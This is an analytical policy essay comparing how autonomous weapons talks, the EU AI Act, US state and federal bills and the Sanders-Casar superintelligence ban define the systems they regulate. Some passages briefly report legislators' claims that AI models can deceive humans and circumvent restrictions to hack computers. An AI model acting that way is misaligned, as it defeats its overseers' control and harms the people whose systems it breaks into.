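On 29 October 2026, 163 states voted in a UN General Assembly committee for a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. According to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*, the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and nine states abstained, including China. Negotiations would have started under majority rule, but in the CCW a single opponent is enough to stop them.

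Majority voting also gives a government that might be outvoted a reason to settle for a concession instead of holding out, as it could with a veto. France, Germany and Italy objected to the AI Act's rules for foundation models but could not block the law on their own, because that takes at least four governments in the Council. They settled for a code of practice, and in February 2024 the ambassadors of all 27 member states approved the text.

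But the need for consensus has not always prevented binding rules. The CCW has five protocols, and supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons cite the one on blinding lasers as a precedent, according to Business Standard's *UN-backed talks consider possible rules on lethal autonomous weapons*. The most recent protocol, on explosive remnants of war, dates from 2003.

The convention also allows states to start negotiations despite a veto. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) explains that under Article 8 a state can propose a protocol in writing, and if a majority of the parties agree, the UN must convene a negotiating conference. A majority is 65 of the 128 parties, and the campaign counted 66 that had already said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. Panama mentioned this route in September, but the treaty's supporters took their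 proposal to the November conference, where decisions required consensus.

States had reasons to keep deciding by consensus. Under Article 8, they must adopt a new protocol "in the same manner" as the convention itself, which they adopted by consensus in 1980, so a state could still veto the protocol at the end. Many governments also wanted the main military powers to take part. South Africa, which supported a negotiating mandate, warned in September against moving the work outside the convention, and South Korea stressed the need to include all major states. Consensus therefore explains much of the delay, but it persists partly because the majority values the participation of the states that use it to block agreement.

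### Governments that regulate themselves

In the Geneva talks, states are writing rules for themselves. EU governments were also doing this when the AI Act touched their own police tools and armed forces, but the changes they made to protect these did little to slow the Act, because it still had plenty of companies to regulate. A treaty on autonomous weapons that exempted armed forces would cover almost nothing.

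A state can refuse to join a treaty, while a company can avoid a statute only by leaving the market, so it is less obvious why Russia or the United States should mind if other governments write a treaty without them. India's statement in September suggests one answer. It asked governments to avoid the "stigmatization" of emerging technologies and warned against parallel sets of rules. A widely accepted treaty can embarrass states that never sign it and make their allies reluctant to host or buy the weapons, so a government that intends to stay out still has a reason to prevent the treaty.

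### What inclusion costs

The AI laws impose few requirements on most of the products they cover, whereas a weapon that meets the Geneva definition could one day be illegal.

California's SB 1047 and SB 53 provide a rough test because they used the same compute threshold. The governor vetoed SB 1047 and, a year later, signed SB 53, which imposed much lighter obligations. The comparison is imperfect because the bills' other scope criteria differed and the veto message criticised SB 1047's scope as well as its obligations.

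The laser protocol complicates the argument because states agreed by consensus to ban a whole category of weapon, but they gave up little by doing so. The protocol covers lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to unenhanced vision. It does not cover rangefinders or lasers aimed at an enemy's optical equipment, even if they blind somebody by accident. The legal form of a rule therefore matters less than the military value of what it forbids. Autonomous weapons have growing military value, and Russia told the September meeting that it already saw "big advantages" in them.

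The way the United States and Russia negotiated in September fits this account, because they used their leverage more on obligations than on scope. Both accepted a fairly wide characterisation of autonomous weapons, but IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), citing The Washington Post, reports that they forced the removal of several safeguards, including a requirement for humans to review targets that AI had selected.

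### What an inspector can count

Legislators could agree on a numerical threshold for frontier models without agreeing on what made a model dangerous. Diplomats had no unit for measuring autonomy, so they had to argue over which verbs to use in the definition.

The difficulty of measuring autonomy probably slowed the drafting, but it cannot account for most of the twelve years. The EU's definition of an AI system contains no number and depends on the vague word "infers", yet it became law in three years. Autonomy also became no easier to measure before governments agreed on the characterisation. The American delegate gave two other reasons why agreement had "long eluded us": the technology was changing quickly, and states did not want to cover too much or too little.

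Checking compliance matters more once a rule is binding. A government that gives up a weapon wants to know that its rivals have done the same, but an inspector can't confirm that by looking at a drone, because a software setting may determine whether it waits for human approval. This uncertainty makes a ban harder to accept, even if everybody agrees on what it covers.

### The cluster munitions treaty

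A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that scatters smaller explosives over an area. Many of these fail to explode on landing and later kill civilians. In November 2006 the CCW's parties could not agree to negotiate a ban, so Norway invited willing governments to Oslo the following February. On 30 May 2008, 107 states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin. The conference's rules allowed a two-thirds vote if consensus failed, but the states did not need one.

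The convention defines a cluster munition as a conventional munition designed to disperse or release explosive submunitions that each weigh less than 20 kilograms. Article 2 then excludes a munition that meets all of these conditions:

- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
- Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object.
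- Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
- Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

The exclusion spared the German SMArt 155 and the BONUS, which France and Sweden developed together. Each is an artillery shell that releases two heavy submunitions, which scan the ground as they fall and fire at any armoured vehicle they find. All three governments took part in the negotiations. The American CBU-105 bomb also uses sensors to find vehicles, but it releases 40 small warheads and does not qualify for the exclusion. The United States did not attend the Dublin talks.

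Self-interest did not decide everything. A limit of three submunitions would have protected the European shells as well as a limit of ten. Britain had to give up a helicopter rocket whose nine submunitions met the limit on number but weighed far less than four kilograms each. It also had to give up an artillery shell whose submunitions had self-destruct fuzes. The conditions have a humanitarian purpose, since a few heavy submunitions that look for a vehicle and switch themselves off leave less danger behind than hundreds of small ones.

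The European shells escaped this ban partly because they can find a target without human help, and that same ability makes a weapon autonomous under the ICRC's definition. Under the Geneva text of 2026, the shells' status would probably depend on the mission, as the Harpy's does.

The governments that negotiated the cluster munitions ban in Dublin were writing a rule for themselves, yet they finished in fifteen months. Negotiating a ban, or a rule that binds the negotiators, is therefore not enough to cause a long delay. Numerical limits made it easier to agree on which weapons to exclude from the ban. But the comparison with the CCW is imperfect because Norway's process changed who took part as well as how they could vote. The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel did not sign the treaty, and governments that want a treaty usually agree on one sooner.

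Requiring consensus can also protect a strong rule from a weaker one. In November 2011, the CCW again failed to agree on cluster munitions. A draft protocol with American support would have banned those produced before 1980. About fifty governments, many of which had already joined the stricter treaty, rejected it because it would have appeared to authorise newer types.

Leaving the big powers out of the Convention on Cluster Munitions had drawbacks. According to a 2026 working paper prepared for the convention's review conference, states are joining more slowly, one party has withdrawn, and states outside the treaty still use, transfer and produce the weapons.

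### The Review Conference of November 2026

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted the CCW to try again. As Løvold (2026) reports in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, they proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol that year based on the elements agreed in September. Later in October, Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the responsible committee, suggested a slower schedule of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028.

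The conference opened on 16 November. Russia objected to letting observers, including the EU and civil society groups, join the debate, which blocked the agenda on the first day. The main dispute then moved into closed meetings. The fullest account is Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Its publisher, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty, and parts of the account rest on what unnamed delegates said. It traces the mandate through these versions:

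- By Thursday evening, the draft offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
- On Friday afternoon, a new draft proposed a "framework protocol" that would mostly specify and codify existing law.
- Overnight, this became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements".
- At about two on Saturday morning, the text was "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
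- By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had disappeared.

Russia reportedly objected to both phrases that changed in the last step, and its delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind. The conference's president, Julien Thöni, also told reporters that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

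The verb may matter less than the effort to remove it suggests. In 2019 the UN General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the result was a binding treaty. The Geneva mandate, however, names only an instrument, not a convention. The expert group has until 2028 to develop the text and recommend its legal status, which could be a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding instrument was "still open". Løvold stresses that Russia and the United States can still veto one.

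Both are right, but either state could already have blocked a finished protocol. The new mandate makes that veto easier to use, because they can object to binding status in general without explaining which rule they refuse to accept.

### A definition without consequences

The reports of the November conference describe disputes over procedure, the verb, the type of instrument and its purpose, but none mentions an attempt to reopen the characterisation. Eleven weeks earlier, the same governments had accepted it as one of several elements "without prejudging" the nature of any instrument. Italy praised it as broad enough to be refined further in a future negotiation. A government that dislikes part of the definition has therefore lost little by accepting it, because it can return to the wording once somebody proposes a binding rule.

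Governments agreed on the scope while they still did not know what would follow from it, and they stopped agreeing when the text mentioned prohibitions. This is good evidence that the talks took longer because of the consequences for weapons that met the definition. The consensus rule made it almost unavoidable to settle the scope first, since a single government worried about those consequences could have blocked the definition too. In 2017, UNIDIR had recommended that states describe the weapons before deciding what to do about them, and this worked insofar as they agreed on the scope.

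The chair told the September meeting that detailed work on a shared text had moved delegations from political positions to legal, military and technical questions. His explanation also deserves some weight, because thirty days of argument over the same paragraphs probably reduced misunderstandings.

Still, the Geneva agreement is weaker evidence of what governments will accept than the EU's. European legislators adopted their definition and its obligations in a single vote, so each government knew roughly what it was agreeing to. In Geneva, the expert group must consider legal status and substance together by 2028. Governments with weapons near the boundary of the definition will then have much more reason to dispute its wording.

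## Which lessons carry over to rules for more advanced AI?

The weapons talks and the AI laws suggest five lessons for anyone drafting rules for more advanced AI:

- Agree on a broad scope first and grade the obligations within it.
- Give a named body the power to update thresholds.
- Back any number with a power to designate systems by capability.
- Cover companies instead of models.
- Define systems by what they do now, and avoid imagined extremes.

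Each faces a serious objection. The last has become urgent because members of Congress are trying to write "superintelligence" into law.

### Broad scope, graded obligations

Governments accept a wide definition more easily when being covered brings few obligations. The US directive on autonomous weapons covers the Phalanx but waives the extra approval for it, and states in Geneva agreed on a characterisation by consensus while its legal consequences were still undecided. Grading the duties also helped widen coverage in California, where SB 53 places light duties on some small firms that an earlier version had exempted.

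EU governments narrowed both the definition of AI and the high-risk category, even though the law graded its obligations by risk. A company with no obligations under a law still has to spend money determining that it has none.

A more serious objection is that a definition accepted before the parties know the obligations is easy to reopen later, as the Geneva text is. Light obligations can also become permanent. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a safety bill in the House of Representatives, and warned that it could forestall stronger regulation. The EU avoided both problems by adopting its scope and its graded duties in a single vote, so the better lesson is to settle definitions and obligations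 together.

### Who changes the number

A legal power to update a threshold does little if nobody uses it. The European Commission had apparently not amended the AI Act's compute threshold by the time enforcement began, whereas the US Commerce Department rewrote its chip export rule within a year of Nvidia's first workaround. The department had one clear aim, which Nvidia's substitute chips visibly defeated, while the Commission has to weigh arguments for both a higher and a lower threshold.

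It might help if a law required the regulator to confirm or change the number by a fixed date each year and publish its reasons. In California, a state department must recommend changes annually, but only legislators can make them now that the attorney general has lost that power.

The main objection to delegation is that changing a threshold changes who can be fined, or even imprisoned, without a vote on a new law. Denmark made a similar complaint about the EU's list of AI techniques. The AI Act addresses this by letting Parliament or the Council block a change. Delegation also gives companies a single office to lobby, and that office can raise a threshold as easily as lower it.

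Updating is harder in the CCW. The Geneva text leaves its description open to revision, but the parties would have to agree on any change by consensus. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, has a simplified procedure for changing its lists of chemicals. Its members added the Novichok nerve agents to them in 2019, the year after attackers used one in Salisbury, England.

### Numbers backed by capability

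The EU can designate a capable model that falls below its threshold, but California and New York cannot. Earlier versions of both states' bills would have partly closed this gap with clauses on benchmark performance and distillation, but legislators removed those clauses.

Capability is harder to establish than compute, and designation gives officials discretion they could use against a company that has quarrelled with the government. The right to a reassessment under EU law is a fairly good safeguard, but clearer criteria would be a better one.

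The weapons talks had no numerical threshold, so their definition depends entirely on capability. But each government judges its own weapons, and no official can declare that a particular drone meets the definition. An international rule on advanced AI that relied on designating particular systems would have to create a regulator with access to them.

### Companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), an essay for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed that frontier AI rules should apply mainly on the basis of a feature of the company, such as its annual spending on AI research and development. They argued that training compute was becoming a poor proxy for a model's risk. Rules about individual models can also miss the many dangers that come from a developer's conduct as a whole, such as how it protects its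 research secrets or uses unreleased models internally.

The state laws already do part of this with their revenue test. A spending test would also cover a company that builds powerful models before it has many customers.

Arms control also puts its duties on the owner. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check whether any new weapon they develop or acquire would be unlawful to use. The duty covers rifles and autonomous drones alike, so it can take effect without a definition of autonomy.

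California's expert working group warned that rules based on a developer's size could cover huge companies that were only experimenting with AI. Counting only AI spending largely avoids this, but small firms with influential models, such as DeepSeek, are still a problem for any rule that uses size to judge danger.

A company-based rule also does little to govern what happens to a model after its developer publishes it. Few of the developers who alter Meta's Llama, for example, spend enough to be covered, although the rule could still govern Meta's decision to release it. This suggests using the company as the trigger for duties about conduct, such as security and internal use, and the model as the trigger for duties such as testing before release.

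### Superintelligence as a legal category

The weapons talks give strong reasons to define systems by their present functions, since a ban based on Britain's 2017 definition or China's 2018 list would not have required either country to give up anything. Campaigners against superintelligence have no products to protect, but their definition is just as extreme. A Future of Life Institute petition, quoted in CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, describes AI that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The mathematician I. J. Good used a similar test in the 1960s for an "ultraintelligent machine".

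If the petition's wording became law, it might never apply. A system could prove theorems that no mathematician can and break into any computer network, but still fall outside the definition because people were better at several other things. Mark Zuckerberg's phrase, "AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way", would be even harder to meet. Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* notes that superintelligence has no agreed technical threshold.

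The best objection is that a rule meant to prevent something has to describe it before it exists. States did this when they banned blinding lasers in 1995, before armies regularly used them. But that ban depends on a concrete choice by the laser's designer, and an AI developer makes no comparable choice between building a superintelligence and building a very good research assistant.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

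Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill on 23 September 2026 that would ban superintelligence permanently, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

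The sponsors' definition changed in the three weeks before they introduced the bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary that Sanders and Casar released on 3 September, covered systems whose capabilities "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", as well as systems that developers could easily modify to reach that level. The press release of 23 September, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, requires a system to exceed human performance "across most domains". The sponsors, who had no AI products of their own, narrowed the definition by dropping "match" and replacing "a broad range" with "most".

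Neither version specifies which humans an AI should be compared with. Today's leading models outperform the average adult at many kinds of intellectual work, and the best specialists at some. A court that compared a chatbot already on sale with the average adult might find it superintelligent, while a court that compared it with the best specialist in each field might not.

A second test covers systems able to destroy or disempower humanity. That describes the danger directly, but an inspector can't safely demonstrate that ability, so a prosecutor would have to rely on forecasts.

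The bill also relies on a compute threshold. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the pause applies to systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, the same figure as the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Crossing it adds duties in the EU, but under the bill a developer would have to stop. The pause would end only when the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules, and smaller firms would keep growing towards the threshold in the meantime.

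The bill's widest clause covers any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill lists six such traits and forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that shows even one. The first is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions.

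Del Schlangen objects in Reason that these traits describe AI already in use. Schlangen's best evidence is the sponsors' own statement, in a press release, that models can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers and can automate research to build smarter AI. Reason is a libertarian magazine that tends to oppose regulation, but this argument does not depend on its politics. Schlangen also points out that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. The maximum is 20 years in prison, so a vague definition has serious consequences.

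The sponsors might answer that they meant to cover existing systems, since they promised in their press release to "immediately halt" certain dangerous capabilities. Even so, the clause is wider than their stated purpose. The release refers to AI that develops new AI "instead of humans", but the bill's wording would also cover a coding assistant that greatly speeds up human researchers. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and praised the technology's medical potential, but the models that help medical researchers are often the same ones that help AI researchers.

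The trait of deceiving humans could reach even further. If it applies to systems of every size, a poker program that bluffs might qualify.

| Wording | Where it comes from | What it would probably cover in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | Future of Life Institute petition | Nothing |
| Matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of domains | Sponsors' summary, 3 September | The leading models |
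| Exceeds humans across most domains | Sponsors' press release, 23 September | Depends on which humans |
| Able to destroy or disempower humanity | Both sponsors' texts | Nothing that a regulator could prove |
| Trained with 10^25 or more operations | The bill's pause | Dozens of models |
| Can automate or greatly accelerate AI research | The bill's first precursor trait | The leading models and many coding tools |

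A definition that covers nothing can win wide support because nobody has to change anything, while one that covers every leading model gives every leading company a reason to oppose it. Roll Call quotes the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, a group worried about the same risks, as preferring "a more measured approach".

### Recursive self-improvement

In November Casar proposed a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement, the process by which AI designs and builds better AI. He told an interviewer that it might attract Republican support. When asked how the ban would work, he pointed to the broader bill, but Reason reports that the broader bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and doesn't define it.

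The choice of wording resembles the one in Geneva. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* describes recursive self-improvement as models building more advanced versions of themselves "without human input". A company could avoid that definition by having an employee approve each new training run, much as a weapons maker could add a button for a soldier to press. The phrase "greatly accelerate" is too broad, because any useful tool speeds up the people who use it.

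Rules based on a measured quantity would avoid both extremes. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) describes a study by researchers including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. They want companies to report indicators to governments, such as the share of research that AI has automated, the pace of progress and how companies divide their research spending. They also propose limits on how fast capabilities may grow, and the power to stop high-stakes experiments. Pachocki and Clark signed in a personal capacity, so their support does not commit their employers, but they are further examples of people inside the industry asking for rules that would cover their own work.

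Some of these numbers already exist. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that its systems completed 26 percent of its internal AI research and development with only general direction from people, up from 1 percent in March. If that average rise of five percentage points a month continued, Anthropic would reach a 50 percent threshold around January 2027.

The number depends, however, on what counts as one unit of research and how little supervision counts as "general direction". To stay below a limit, a company could record closer supervision than its staff actually provided. Requiring reports at a low percentage and closer inspection at a higher one is probably safer than imposing a ban at a single percentage, which would give companies the strongest reason to manipulate the figure.

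### Three bills in Congress

The more conventional federal bills do not use the word "superintelligence" in their main duties. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI, with the power to block dangerous models.

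The FRONTIER Act grew out of a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, explains that the draft's binding duties applied to "large frontier developers", companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue that had trained a frontier model. The California, New York and Illinois laws use essentially the same test, which depends on both the company and its model. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI would all have met it.

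Accounts of the version introduced in July differ on what would determine a company's duties. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that obligations would depend on what a system can do. Companies that train frontier models would have to publish information, plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept outside review, while those that only use other firms' AI tools would have the lightest requirements. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that audits and assessments would depend on a company's revenue and resources. Both could be right if capability determines which companies are covered and size determines how much scrutiny they get. Either way, the bill varies its obligations more than the Sanders bill, which relies mainly on bans and a pause.

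Scope would matter most under Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, because nobody could release an advanced AI model without approval. Too narrow a definition would let a dangerous model reach the market without review, while too wide a definition would leave ordinary products waiting for review behind dangerous ones. Companies with models that might be covered would have far more reason to dispute the definition than they had in California, where being covered mostly meant publishing documents.

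The SAFE AI draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Hashim and colleagues. This fits rules that cover companies better than rules that cover models, because evaluators inside a company can see unreleased models and internal research. The draft would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Such limits need a unit for measuring capability, which the state laws and the AI Act have not needed.

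None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, although the June draft would have displaced some of them for three years. So a narrow federal definition would not free developers from their duties in New York or California, and companies would gain less by lobbying for one.

### Comparisons with arms control

The Sanders bill would also direct the US government to seek international agreements against superintelligence, so the record of arms control is directly relevant. Mauricio Baker, in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), concluded that governments could reduce the problems of verifying an AI treaty to a level that proved manageable in nuclear treaties, but only with substantial preparation. This includes developing secure ways to inspect AI chips and setting up an early, incomplete inspection system that governments can expand quickly.

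In a 2024 study of agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and on export controls, Akash Wasil and colleagues stressed verification, enforcement and ways to adapt to rapid technical change. Matthijs Maas compared military AI with nuclear weapons in 2019 and argued that many military AI systems would remain prone to accidents that assurances of meaningful human control could not prevent.

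These papers mainly study institutions and compliance. They do not test the five lessons about definitions, but they do suggest an inference about wording. Inspectors could count chips and estimate training compute, so they could check compliance with a treaty that used those measures. Under a treaty against AI that exceeds humans "across most domains", they would be left arguing about test results, and under one against research "without human input", they would need to know what a company's employees had really decided. Compute is a worse measure of danger than either phrase, but governments that distrust one another may still prefer it.
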